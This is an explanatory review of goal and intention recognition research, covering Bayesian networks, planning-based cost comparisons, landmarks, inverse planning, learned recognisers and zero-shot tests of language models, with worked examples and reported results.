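In Han and Pereira's example, an elderly man is looking around his living room. He would do this with probability 0.9 if he wanted a book, 0.8 if he wanted the TV remote control, 0.7 if he wanted a drink and 0.2 if he wanted the light switch. If he wants both a drink and the remote control, noisy-OR gives a probability of 1 − (0.3 × 0.2), or 0.94. An expert only has to supply the four numbers, whereas a full table for four intentions would have 16 rows. Ten intentions would need ten numbers instead of 1,024 rows.

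If the light is on and the television is off, the posterior probabilities are 0.71 for the book, 0.50 for the remote control, 0.49 for the drink and 0.01 for the light switch. When the man then opens the fridge, the program removes the light switch from the network and adds food, which becomes the most probable intention at 0.63, ahead of the book at 0.57 and the drink at 0.55.

Under this formula, the probability that the man looks around is zero if he has none of the listed intentions, so the program has to attribute his behaviour to something on the list. When the light is off, the model rules out the other three intentions and gives the light switch a probability of 1, even if the man is looking around because he heard a noise. Engineers can avoid this by adding an "other reasons" cause with a small probability, but they have to choose that number as well.

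### The fox and the crow

Pereira and Han work through a complete example based on Aesop's fable in which a fox praises a crow, hoping that she will sing and drop her cheese. Their crow can recognise intentions, and she considers three: the fox may want food, want her territory or want to please her. He may have more than one at once. In the network's top layer, the possible reasons for these intentions are that he is hungry (probability 1/2) and that he is friendly (probability 1/100).

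They wrote the network in P-log, a language that, like ProbLog, allows a logic program to contain probabilities. One rule, for example, gives a fox who is unfriendly and hungry a probability of 9/10 of wanting food. The full set of probabilities for his intentions is:

| The fox is | Food | Territory | Pleasing her |
|---|---|---|---|
| unfriendly and hungry | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| unfriendly and not hungry | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
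| friendly and hungry | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| friendly and not hungry | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

A fox who wants food and also wants to please the crow praises her with probability 0.95. The probability is 0.6 if he wants food but not to please her, and 0.8 if he wants to please her but doesn't want food. It is 0.01 if he wants only territory, and 0.001 if he wants none of the three.

The priors follow from these tables. For food, the calculation averages over the four kinds of fox:

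0.99 × (½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.2) + 0.01 × (½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.01) ≈ 0.549

The next table compares the priors with the posteriors that Pereira and Han report. It also gives the probability of praise with and without each intention, calculated from the same numbers.

| Intention | Prior | Posterior after praise | Praise if he has it | Praise if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.549 | 0.932 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
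| Territory | 0.892 | 0.884 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Pleasing her | 0.038 | 0.090 | 0.85 | 0.34 |

The posteriors add up to more than 1 because the fox can have several intentions at once. Food and territory both have high posteriors. The praise is good evidence that the fox wants food, because he is about 11 times as likely to praise the crow if he wants food as if he doesn't. The praise slightly lowers the probability that he wants her territory, which is high only because the model assumes that nearly every fox is unfriendly and that nine in ten unfriendly foxes want the crow's territory. The praise more than doubles the probability that he wants to please her, but that probability remains low because so few foxes do.

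The crow's territory is only a tree, which is little use to a fox. The logic program has rules for this case, which cut the probability that an unfriendly fox wants the territory from 0.9 to 0.01, and the probability for a friendly one to zero. The posterior for territory falls from 0.884 to 0.0099. The new prior is also 0.0099, so the praise again makes practically no difference. An observer who saw only the posteriors could not tell that they came from the assumptions about foxes and not from anything this fox did.

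Adjusting the network in this way is the main reason for putting it inside a logic program. Han and Pereira use similar rules for the man in his living room. If he last ate more than three hours ago, the probability that he is hungry becomes 0.9. Rules can also shorten the list of candidate intentions before the program builds a network. In one version of the example, a burglar alarm is ringing while the light and the television are on. The rules exclude the possibility that he is looking for a book, water or the light switch, which leaves only a weapon. In *Intention-based Decision Making via Intention Recognition and its Applications*, Han and Pereira embed the fox network in a program that also decides what the crow should do next.

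### A test on Linux commands

Han and Pereira tested their method on records of commands that people typed in the Linux operating system. The records came from 56 students, faculty and staff in the computer science department at the University of Rochester. Each person received a task, such as finding a file with a given name, and said afterwards whether they had succeeded. The 547 sessions cover 19 goals and 43 different commands, and range in length from one command to 60, with an average of about six. People's skill varied, and some used the wrong commands, which makes the goals harder to recognise.

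The program estimated the probability of each command under each goal by counting. If a tenth of the commands that people typed while looking for a file were "ls", then "ls" had a probability of 0.1 under that goal. Since each person had one goal at a time, the program needed only this formula to rank the goals:

P(goal | commands) ∝ P(goal) × P(command 1 | goal) × … × P(command m | goal)

Han and Pereira left out one session at a time, trained the program on all the others and tested it on the one they had left out. After each command, the program named the most probable goal if its posterior was above a confidence threshold, and otherwise answered "don't know". They used three measures, averaged over the sessions:

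- Precision is the share of the program's answers that were right.
- Recall is the number of right answers divided by the number of times the program could have answered, including the times it declined.
- Convergence measures how early the program settled on the right goal and stayed with it. A program that is right from the start scores 100 per cent.

| Goals named each time | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Convergence |
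|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 78.6% | 30.8% | 72.2% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 84.7% | 46.9% | 79.9% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 87.0% | 51.8% | 82.2% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 88.3% | 61.2% | 82.4% |

In the rows with more than one goal, an answer counts as right if the true goal is among those named.

The low recall in the first row means that the program usually named no goal. Out of every 100 commands, it named the right goal after about 31, named a wrong one after about 8 and answered "don't know" after about 61. These numbers are approximate because the published figures are averages over sessions. In a typical session of six commands, the program would name a goal only two or three times. This might be acceptable for an assistant that offers help when it can, but not for a program that has to respond to every command. Lowering the threshold would raise recall but also lead to more mistakes. Raising it past a certain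 point reduced both precision and convergence.

The best earlier results for precision and convergence came from Armentano and Amandi, who used a model that takes the order of commands into account. Han and Pereira report 14 per cent better precision and 13.3 per cent better convergence for a single guess, with smaller improvements for two and three guesses. They also report better recall than Blaylock and Allen, the only earlier researchers to publish that measure. Han and Pereira suspected that Armentano and Amandi had helped their own results by preparing the data in finer detail.

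The test was easier than real use in several ways. The program had the actual frequency of each goal, because the people who collected the data set these frequencies when they assigned the tasks. Han and Pereira also reported each result at the threshold that worked best, as earlier researchers had done, but in real use the threshold has to be set in advance. The 56 people contributed an average of about ten sessions each, so the training data usually included other sessions by the person being tested.

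The test also leaves out most of the method's distinctive features. The Linux records contain no information about context, and nobody changes goals during a session, so the network had no layer of reasons. With only one goal at a time, it didn't need noisy-OR either. The results show that a simple probabilistic model can recognise goals from commands, but not whether the three-layer network improves on it. Han and Pereira tested context and changing intentions separately, on simulated players of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game about cooperation.

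The formula also ignores the order of the commands and counts every repetition as new evidence, much as the kitchen program did with repeated sightings of a milk carton. If a command is three times as likely under one goal as under another, a confused user who types it five times shifts the odds by a factor of 243. Inflated posteriors may be one reason the best threshold for a single guess was as high as 0.95.

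### Objections to the numbers

The most basic objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. In 1989, Charniak and Goldman wanted to collect statistics but admitted they had "no idea how to go about doing this". The Linux test shows that a program can learn the probabilities by counting when somebody has recorded both people's actions and their goals. Such records are rare outside laboratories, so experts usually have to estimate the probabilities.

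Strong evidence only partly makes up for a poor prior estimate. If the crow had started with a prior of 10 per cent for food instead of 55 per cent, praise that is 11 times as likely from a fox who wants food would have raised it to about 55 per cent, compared with 93 per cent in the original example. When the evidence is weak, as it is for territory, the posterior stays close to the prior.

Han and Pereira criticise Geib and Goldman's algorithm for giving each intention a fixed prior, whatever the situation. Geib and Goldman agreed that it needed to take account of context. Adding a layer of reasons addresses this, and the example of the tree shows how much one relevant fact can matter. But someone still has to decide which facts are relevant, and the observer has to be able to detect them. For example, a camera can detect whether the television is on more easily than whether a man is thirsty.

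The algorithm also treats intentions as independent. In practice, one intention often makes another more or less likely, and some can't go together. The three-layer network captures some of these connections through shared reasons. Hunger, for example, makes the fox more likely to want food and less likely to want to please the crow. Han and Pereira merge intentions that exclude each other into a single variable that can take only one value.

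This choice can change the answer completely. If the fox can have at most one of the three intentions, applying their merging rule to the original tables gives posteriors of about 87 per cent for food, 10 per cent for pleasing the crow and 3 per cent for territory. Territory had a posterior of 88 per cent when the fox could have several intentions, because he could want the territory and also praise the crow to get the cheese. If he can want only one thing, the praise makes territory much less likely, since a fox who wanted only territory would hardly ever praise her.

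The merging rule works only for intentions that fully exclude each other. Many intentions compete for time or money, so a person can pursue two of them at once but usually won't. Han and Pereira suggested adding a hidden variable to represent these looser conflicts, but they had not yet worked out how. They also had no records of people pursuing several intentions at once, so they couldn't test how well their method handles such cases.

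## Asking which goal the actions serve efficiently

The planning approach calculates the probability of each action under each intention, so nobody has to estimate it or derive it from records. It treats a goal as more likely the more efficiently the observed actions would achieve it.

A major advantage of this approach is that nobody has to write down the plans, because a planner works them out from a model of the possible actions and their costs. If someone bricks up a door, the designer removes one action from the model and the planner finds new routes, whereas the owner of a plan library would have to rewrite every plan that used the door. The planner can also find a way into a house before a burglar has chosen which window to use.

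This approach can also handle combined goals, as when someone who needs bread and stamps makes one trip that passes both shops. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), point out that it often isn't clear how to merge separate plans from a library into a plan for both goals. A planner doesn't have this problem, because "bread and stamps" is just another goal. However, the observer still needs a list of candidate goals, and the approach doesn't help produce one.

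### Comparing the costs of plans

Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method accepts a goal only if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in order. Other actions may come between them, so the observer can miss some steps.

To run the test, the program gives the planner a list of the observed actions, which it can only check off in order. The planner finds the most efficient plan that reaches the goal, then the most efficient plan that also completes the list. If the two plans are equally efficient, the observed actions fit the goal without waste.

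One of their examples uses lettered blocks in a single pile, with S on top, then T, A, R, E and Y. Someone is rearranging them to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray" from the top down. The observer sees the person lift T off A, later lift R off E, and later still pick T up from the table. In "tray", T goes on top, so the person has to put it aside and pick it up again at the end. In "yeast", T goes at the bottom and can stay on the table, and "year" doesn't use it, so "tray" is the only goal that all three actions serve efficiently.

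The test often leaves several possible goals. In a set of block problems where the goal was one of about 20 words, an average of ten words remained after the first tenth of the actions, and two after the first half. Finding optimal plans took 20 minutes or more per problem. A faster planner, which finds good but not necessarily optimal plans, took 8 to 24 seconds, and its list of remaining words overlapped with the exact list by 59 to 96 per cent.

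A bigger problem is that one wasted step can eliminate the true goal. In 2010 Ramírez and Geffner gave the example of someone who crosses a grid by a slightly roundabout route. No cheapest path to any of the six possible destinations matches the route, so the 2009 test rejects all six. Their new method ranks the goals instead, using this formula:

P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−β × [c(G, O) − c(G, not O)])

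Here c(G, O) is the lowest cost of any plan for goal G that includes the observations, and c(G, not O) is the lowest cost of any plan for G that doesn't. The higher the first cost is relative to the second, the less likely it is that an agent with that goal would have acted this way. The parameter β sets how strongly the agent avoids waste. Bayes' rule then combines the resulting likelihood with the prior for each goal.

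The method's accuracy depends on how well it estimates the cost of plans. With a planner that always found the lowest-cost plan, the true word was among the most probable in every block problem. With a planner that stopped at the first plan it found, the true word was among the most probable in only 73 per cent of the problems, even when the program saw every action. The first planner took between 20 and 35 minutes per problem, and the second took less than a minute.

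### A worked example on a grid

At the end of their 2009 paper, Ramírez and Geffner suggested a simpler way to rank goals that is easy to work through by hand. For each goal, the observer measures how much the observed actions add to the cost of the lowest-cost plan, then weights the goal by exp(−extra cost).

Suppose a man starts at (0,0) on an open grid and moves one square at a time, right, left, up or down. Before he moves, he is equally likely to be going to A at (6,0), B at (0,6) or C at (6,6). The shortest path is 6 steps to A, 6 to B and 12 to C. The observer sees him walk straight to (3,0) and then take one step up to (3,1).

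| Goal | Extra steps at (3,0) | Probability | Extra steps at (3,1) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.499 | 2 | 0.119 |
| B | 6 | 0.001 | 6 | 0.002 |
| C | 0 | 0.499 | 0 | 0.879 |

The straight walk fits A and C equally well, but makes B very unlikely, since he would have to walk back the three steps he has just taken. The step up points to C rather than A. He has now taken four steps and is still four steps from A, so reaching A would take eight steps when the shortest route takes six. Reaching C through the same squares still takes the minimum of 12.

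These probabilities depend on equal priors. If nine times as many people go to A as to C, A is still slightly more likely than C at (3,1), by 55 per cent to 45.

The 2010 formula gives a different answer for the straight walk. With β at 1, A has a probability of 0.64 and C has 0.36. The only lowest-cost path to A starts with these three steps, but someone going to C could have gone up first, so the walk is better evidence for A. Masters and Sardina proved in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017) that the two ways of measuring cost differ only when every lowest-cost path to a goal includes the observations, as it does for A. Otherwise, the cost difference in the 2010 formula equals the extra cost over the optimum. The exception never came up in their randomly generated problems.

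Neither measure takes full account of the number of paths. The grid has 924 cheapest paths to C, and 84 of them begin with three steps to the right. If people chose among the cheapest paths at random, the straight walk would be 11 times as likely for someone going to A as for someone going to C, and A would have a probability of about 92 per cent. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that their formula leaves out the number of paths, because it represents all the plans of a given kind by the cheapest one. Masters and Sardina show that the formula can't distinguish a goal with two cheapest paths from one with 3,003.

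They also proved that an observer who only wants to rank the destinations can ignore the route. The observer takes the distance from the person's present position to each goal and subtracts the distance from the starting point to that goal. At (3,1) this gives −2 for A, 2 for B and −4 for C, which ranks them in the same order as before. An airport could therefore calculate in advance the places where a particular gate becomes the most probable destination, and start tracking people only when they reach one of them.

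### Counting the steps that every plan needs

Planning is slow, so some programs avoid most of it by using landmarks. A landmark is a fact or action that must occur in every plan for a goal. To enter a locked room, for example, a person must have the key, however they get it. Ramon Pereira, Nir Oren and Felipe Meneguzzi developed a recogniser that finds the landmarks for each candidate goal and scores the goal by the share of its landmarks that the agent has achieved.

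A program can score each goal by the fraction of its landmarks achieved so far, where landmarks are the things every plan for that goal needs. Suppose the landmarks for tea are hot water, a cup and a tea bag; for coffee, hot water, a cup and coffee; and for pasta, hot water, a pan, pasta and sauce. If someone boils water and takes out a cup, tea and coffee each score 2/3 and pasta scores 1/4. The program can find the landmarks before the person acts, and then it only has to check which ones have been achieved.

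Landmarks work well where people cannot avoid bottlenecks, such as locked doors or blocks that are in the way. They are no use on the open grid, because a person can reach A by a path that avoids any given square along the way. This leaves only the start and the destination as landmarks, so the observer learns nothing until the person arrives. Landmarks also don't measure waste, so someone who opens every cupboard twice before taking out the cup gets the same score as someone who goes straight to it.

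### How people judge goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum independently had the same idea, as a theory of how people understand one another. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), they proposed that people infer others' goals from their actions by assuming that others plan fairly efficiently. Their model is more demanding than Ramírez and Geffner's. It calculates the value of every possible action in every situation for every goal, and it requires an unbroken record of what the agent has done so far.

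They tested it on people who watched a figure move around a simple maze with three marked places. At certain points the figure stopped, and the viewers rated how likely each place was to be its goal. The researchers compared these ratings with several models. One assumed a single fixed goal, a second allowed the goal to change, and a third allowed for a stop before the final destination. A fourth did no planning and only considered whether the latest movement had brought the figure closer to each place.

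The model with changeable goals matched the average ratings best, with a correlation above 0.9, but the simple rule about the latest movement did nearly as well. A second experiment distinguished the two by asking viewers to judge what the goal had been at an earlier moment. The simple rule did clearly worse here because it ignores what happened afterwards. In a third experiment, viewers saw paths that made most sense with a stop on the way, and the model that allowed for such stops did best.

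The experiments are good evidence that people take efficiency into account when judging an animated figure's goal in a small maze. They don't show that people's judgements are correct, because the figure had no actual goal. The researchers also adjusted the models' settings to fit the ratings.

But in experiments by Berkovitz (2018), described in *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition*, people who watched movements and guessed their goals were often quick to recognise the goal of a very inefficient movement and slower when the movement was optimal. One reason may be that an optimal movement can fit more than one goal. In the grid, the straight walk to (3,0) is an optimal way to start towards C, but it looks just like a walk to A.

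### Agents who waste effort

Supporters of the planning approach mainly disagree about how efficient they should expect the observed agent to be. Meneguzzi and Pereira's *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* (2021) describes optimal or near-optimal behaviour as probably the field's most common assumption. If the assumption is too strict, the observer rejects the true goal after the agent makes a small mistake, but if it is too loose, almost any behaviour fits almost any goal and watching the agent rules out very few.

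The 2010 method lowers the probability of a goal gradually as the cost rises, but Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, found that it can also raise the probability as the agent's behaviour gets stranger. In their example, an agent sets off efficiently towards one of three goals, and the method gives that goal a probability of 0.969. The agent then walks in a loop back to the same square, which serves none of the goals, yet the probability rises to 0.984.

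The same thing happens on the grid. At (3,1), the 2010 formula gives C a probability of 0.80. If the man walks round a block of four squares back to (3,1), this rises to 0.88. The loop adds four steps to the route to every goal, so it should not count as evidence for C. The rise occurs because the formula gives a goal that requires no extra steps only an even chance of producing the observations, which understates its lead over the other goals. This effect disappears once every goal requires many extra steps. The simpler weighting avoids the rise but is no better at detecting that something is wrong, because the four steps cancel out and C stays at 0.879 however many times he goes round.

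Masters and Sardina want an observer to become less confident when an agent's behaviour stops making sense. The observer must first be able to detect this without knowing the agent's goal. Peeling potatoes is a waste of time for someone making fried eggs, but it is the right start for boiled potatoes. Heating the oven, however, serves none of the possible goals if the only candidates are fried eggs, boiled potatoes and chicken soup. Masters and Sardina therefore count one course of action as less rational than another if it is less efficient whichever goal the agent has.

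Their method estimates how efficient the agent is from its past behaviour and adjusts the goпals' probabilities accordingly. The goals stay in the same order, but their probabilities become more equal the less rational the agent appears. Lowering β has this kind of effect. With β at 0.1 instead of 1, the simple weighting at (3,1) gives C 42 per cent, A 35 per cent and B 23 per cent. An assistant that acts only on confident guesses would then wait, and a guard might take the lower confidence as a sign that someone is trying to mislead him.

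But the guard can't tell from the fall which explanation is right. The agent may be drunk, deceptive or following a cost model the observer didn't expect. A wheelchair user who goes round a building to avoid the stairs appears to be wasting effort if the model gives stairs the same cost as level ground. Mistaken beliefs can have the same effect, as when someone walks to a shop without knowing it is shut. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* (2011), extended their method to agents who can't see everything and whose actions have uncertain results. The agent and the observer still share a model of the world, except that the observer doesn't know the agent's goal.

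Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2020) argue that the observer should model how people come to make mistakes. An agent in their model plans only a little way ahead, because its search is partly random and uses limited computation. It carries out that partial plan and then plans again. The observer simulates many such agents with different goals. After each observed action, it gives more weight to the simulated agents whose plans match the action, and extends those plans. A reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, found it surprising that so little earlier work had tried to recognise the goals of agents with limited resources.

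The difference matters most when a plan fails. Suppose a player in a puzzle wants a gem behind a locked door, but uses the only key on a different door. No plan that includes this action can reach the gem, so the 2010 formula gives the gem a probability of zero. But a player who looks only a few moves ahead could easily make this mistake while trying to get the gem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their observer in four settings, and it recognised goals better than methods that treat mistakes only as random departures from optimal behaviour. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) extends the idea to people who confuse their goal with something similar, or who mean to do one thing and do another. It also compares the model's inferences with people's judgements in a puzzle with gems behind doors and a task with blocks.

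These models explain more kinds of behaviour, but the designer must also choose how far ahead the agent looks and how often it makes mistakes. Different choices can lead to different inferred goals. Closer study of the behaviour won't always show which choice is right, because behaviour alone provably cannot determine both what an agent wants and how well it plans.

### Test sets made by planners

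Most tests of these methods use problems that Ramírez and Geffner published or later problems derived from them. To make each test, researchers had a planner solve a problem and then hid some of the steps. The recogniser therefore usually observes another planner, much like the one it uses to predict behaviour. Researchers also test large language models on these problems, so any bias in the problems affects comparisons between approaches.

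Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) object in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* that these problems don't include different plans for the same goal. They made five plans for each goal in Ramírez and Geffner's collection and ran a landmark recogniser on them. In one block problem with half the actions missing, the recogniser found the right arrangement for only one of the five plans.

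They then measured the recogniser's precision, the share of the goals it named that were right, giving it credit for a goal only if it succeeded on a minimum share of the five plans.

| Share of actions observed | No minimum | At least three of five plans | All five plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 31% | 13% |
| 50% | 91% | 80% | 54% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 93% |

When the recogniser sees everything, it hardly matters which plan the agent chose. With a tenth of the actions, it matters a great deal.

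The evidence for bias in the old tests is weaker. Abdelwahed and colleagues report that the recogniser was 85 per cent accurate on the old problems with a tenth of the actions observed. On the new ones, its accuracy ranges from 95 per cent with no minimum to 76 per cent when all five plans must succeed. It falls below the old figure only under the stricter standards, which the old test didn't apply. Accuracy is also a lenient measure, because each wrong goal that the program rejects counts as a correct answer. With 20 candidates, a program that always names one wrong goal is still 90 per cent accurate, because it correctly rejects the other 18 wrong goals.

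### Goals made of smaller tasks

People plan a dinner by choosing dishes, such as a soup and a dessert, and then working out how to make each one. A hierarchical task network represents this kind of planning by listing the ways to break a task into smaller tasks, down to single actions. Höller and colleagues used such networks for goal recognition in 2018, but their program returned only one goal and gave no probabilities.

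The 2018 program could also pick the less likely goal. Suppose the lowest-cost plan for goal 1 has a cost of 4 but doesn't fit the observations, and another with a cost of 6 does. The only plan for goal 2 fits and has a cost of 7. The program picks goal 1, because 6 is less than 7. But goal 2 explains the observations better, because an agent with goal 1 would have had to pass up a lower-cost plan to act as observed. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by comparing the best plan that fits the observations with the best plan overall, much as Ramírez and Geffner did in 2010. Its model also includes the probability that the agent would choose each way of breaking down the task, the order in which it does the steps, and how far it has got.

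The method was tested on a kitchen with 5 starters, 30 main courses and 5 desserts, which makes more than 1,000 possible meals. The table shows how often the top answer was exactly right when the program saw every action up to a given point.

| Share of the plan completed | Zhang and colleagues | Höller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.5% | 6.0% |
| 40% | 44.0% | 32.6% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 80.9% |
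| 80% | 80.3% | 91.5% |

The new method is better early on, when a helper would most need it, and worse later. Zhang and colleagues attribute the later result to the test, in which the cooks were planners that always minimised cost, as the older method assumes. A simpler version that compared only plan costs gave correct top answers almost exactly as often as the older method, so the early improvement seems to come from the fuller model of how a cook works through a task. The new method took about 24 seconds per problem, compared with 5.

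One stray action can make the older program give a wrong answer or none. When the researchers took a correct recording of someone making spaghetti carbonara and inserted a step that added milk to another pan, the program reported that the cook was also making vanilla pudding. When the inserted step added spaghetti to a third pan instead, it returned no answer. In theory, the new method can treat such a step as irrelevant and keep carbonara as a possible goal, but this requires a planner that can insert extra actions, which the researchers didn't have.

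Hierarchies also lose part of the advantage of planning, because somebody has to write down how a cook makes carbonara. A cook who makes it another way is as much of a problem as one whose plan is missing from a library.

### Making a goal easy to recognise

If an observer expects efficient behaviour, an agent can choose actions that make its goal clear. Researchers call a plan legible if it makes the agent's goal easy to tell apart from the alternatives. A robot going to C on the grid could move right six squares and then up six, but until it turned, an observer would think A just as likely. If it moves right one square and then up one, C already has a probability of 79 per cent, and the total distance is the same.

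Legibility usually reduces efficiency more than that. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, had a planner produce up to 200 different plans for a goal. A simulated observer guessed the goal after each step of each plan, and the program chose the plan that made the guesses most accurate. Across nine kinds of problem, the chosen plans scored on average 54 per cent higher for legibility than the most efficient plans, but were about twice as long. In the block problems they were about six times as long, partly because the program could raise the score by repeating actions needlessly. A small penalty for length reduced the gain in legibility to 16 per cent and the extra length to 36 per cent. A larger penalty removed almost all of both.

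A robot has to consider what the observer knows. In one example, a rescue robot moves through a building while a commander follows it on a map that doesn't show the rubble. A detour round a blocked corridor is efficient for the robot, but to the commander it may look like a change of destination. The robot therefore has to consider how its route looks on the commander's map, and may do better to climb over some of the rubble.

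These tests used a simulated observer instead of people. The observer judges goals by how efficiently the actions serve them, so a plan that scores well is legible to a program that reasons this way. Berkovitz's experiments give some reason to doubt that people would find the same plans easiest to read.

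## Learning to recognise intentions from recorded behaviour

An observer that uses a planner needs someone to describe the possible actions and their costs, and the description can be wrong. Suppose a woman walks to work through the park every morning, although the road is shorter. Once she enters the park, a planner given only the distances rates work as a less likely destination, whereas a program with records of her last fifty walks rates it as more likely. Supporters of the learning approach want programs to learn the connection between actions and intentions from such records, so that habits count as evidence even if no designer foresaw them.

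Records of behaviour can be easier to get than an expert's time, since phones, websites and cameras collect them constantly. Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022), in *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, point out that experts usually have to design planning models by hand, which may be impossible in a very complex setting, and that an incomplete model handles unexpected actions badly. Running a planner during recognition also takes time, while a trained program has already done most of its computation.

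Researchers describe methods that learn to recognise intentions from recorded behaviour as model-free, although many of them do build a model. *A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition* (Amado, Shainkopf and colleagues, 2024) lists 22 systems. Eight infer goals directly from the data. The other 14 first use the data to build an approximate model, such as a plan library extracted from activity logs, and then reason with it.

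### Counting which actions go with which goals

The simplest way to learn from records is to count. Blaylock and Allen (2004), in *Statistical Goal Parameter Recognition*, used 457 successful sessions from the Linux records that Han and Pereira later worked with. Their program ranks the goals with this formula:

P(goal | commands) ∝ P(goal) × P(command 1 | goal) × P(command 2 | command 1, goal) × …

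Unlike Han and Pereira's formula, this one takes some account of order, because the probability of each command depends on the previous command. Each new command requires only one multiplication per goal, so the program is fast.

The program's single best prediction was right 35 per cent of the time, and its top two predictions included the right goal 67 per cent of the time. Much of the improvement seems to come from pairs of similar goals, such as finding a file by its name and finding one by its extension. The program also confused goals with their parts. Moving a file requires finding it first, so the program often predicted that finding it was the whole goal. In *Fast Hierarchical Goal Schema Recognition*, Blaylock and Allen later built a recogniser that identifies goals at several levels of a plan at once.

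Taking order into account also requires much more data. With 19 goals and 43 commands, there are about 35,000 probabilities for pairs of commands, and the 457 sessions contain only about 2,800 commands. Han and Pereira's formula needs 817 probabilities, which may partly explain why it did better on a slightly larger set of the same records.

Blaylock and Allen's program also fills in the details of a goal, such as which file the user wants to move. It learns which position in a command usually holds the detail and ignores the particular name. For example, the first item after "mv" is often the file the user wants to move. The program can therefore name a file that never appeared in its training data.

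### Learning how to reach each goal

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to a reward. Amado and colleagues use it to learn a separate table for each candidate goal. During training, a simulated agent receives 100 points for reaching the goal and nothing for anything else. Each table lists estimates of how many points each action will eventually bring in each situation, reduced by 10 per cent for every further step. The observer then picks the goal whose table best fits the observed actions.

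One way to measure the fit is to add up the values of those actions, but this favours nearby goals. If the man on the open grid walks three squares right and one up, fully trained tables would give a total of about 263 for A and 148 for C, even though his last step takes him off every shortest route to A. A second measure avoids this bias by converting the values into probabilities for the actions available in each square.

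Amado and colleagues tested their method on three kinds of puzzle with four candidate goals each. When the program was given a tenth of the actions, usually about one, the second measure had a precision of 80 to 90 per cent. Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method had a precision of 25 to 42 per cent, though it missed the true goal less often because it tended to return several tied goals.

This comparison favours the new method, because its program also received the situation in which each action took place. A version that added up values averaged only 23 per cent precision on a grid puzzle when it received just the actions, about the same as guessing. The new method was also not always better when the agent wasted steps. With four extra steps in each plan and half the actions hidden, adding up values did best on the blocks, with 95 per cent precision, but Ramírez and Geffner's method did best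 on the grid.

The tables in these tests came from a simulation, not from records of the observed agents. They describe how a reward-seeking agent would reach each goal, so the method keeps much of the planners' assumption that people act efficiently. It would not learn that the woman prefers the park unless somebody built that preference into the simulation.

### From the names of actions to a goal

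A neural network can learn to infer goals from actions without a table for each goal. Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task*, trained a network called GRNet that receives only the names of the observed actions, in order. It gives a score between 0 and 1 to every fact that could be part of a goal, such as "block C is on block B". The program then adds up the scores for each candidate goal's facts and picks the goal with the highest total.

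Suppose someone picks up C, stacks it on B and picks up F. In the researchers' illustration, the network gives "C on B" a score of 1.000 and "F on C" a score of 0.017, so a goal with both facts scores 1.017. A goal that needs G on H and H on F scores 0.003. Because the network scores facts separately, it can handle a new combination of facts as long as each fact appeared in its training data.

Chiari and colleagues compared GRNet with a landmark recogniser in six planning domains. Given 30 per cent of the actions, GRNet found the right goal in 53 to 77 per cent of problems, depending on the domain, and the landmark recogniser did so in 39 to 69 per cent. GRNet took an average of 0.06 seconds per problem, while the landmark recogniser took 1.2 seconds.

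GRNet was trained on 55,000 examples for each domain. In a satellite domain, its accuracy was below 40 per cent with a fifth of those examples, and doubling the full number brought little further improvement. A planner generated all the examples, so somebody still had to write a model of the actions.

### Recognising teams

An observer of several agents may have to infer which agents are working together and what each team's goal is. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition …* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, 2026) studies four agents that work in two pairs to stack blocks. There are six ways to assign the agents to the two teams, and each team has 1,092 possible goals, which gives 6 × 1,092², or 7,154,784, combinations of teams and goals.

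The program uses one neural network to estimate, for any possible team and goal, how likely each member was to act as it did. These estimates determine the team's score. A combination divides the agents into two teams and gives each team a goal, and its score is the sum of the two teams' scores. The program can therefore discard a whole grouping if even its best goals could not produce a high enough total. After the last action, it had to assemble only 10 complete combinations. Over a whole run, it was 2.4 to 2.9 times faster than a program that checked every combination, and it ranked the same combination first at every step.

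The program had identified every team and goal correctly by the end of all five runs at each of four levels of random error. Without random errors, it identified the teams correctly after an average of 1.6 steps, but it didn't identify both goals correctly until an average of step 6.4 of 7, which would be too late for most kinds of help. The teams were probably easy to identify because each had its own blocks. The observer also saw every action, and Thomas and colleagues leave shared blocks and missing observations to future work.

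### Asking a language model

A large language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, so it might recognise goals without any training on the task. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues tested this in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (May 2026), where "zero-shot" means that the models received no worked examples. The problems came from four planning domains: stacking blocks, activities on a campus, deliveries by truck, and robots at a dock.

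Each prompt described the possible actions, the starting situation, the candidate goals and the observed actions. The model had to score every goal, list those tied for the highest score, and then explain its answer. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was anywhere in the list. The table gives averages over all four domains and includes a landmark recogniser for comparison.

| Recogniser | Accuracy, 10% of actions | Accuracy, 50% | Accuracy, 100% | Goals listed at 10% | Precision at 10% | Precision at 100% |
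|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% | 1.3 | 39.4% | 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% | 4.9 | 27.6% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% | 4.6 | 14.9% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% | 4.1 | 16.4% | 32.1% |
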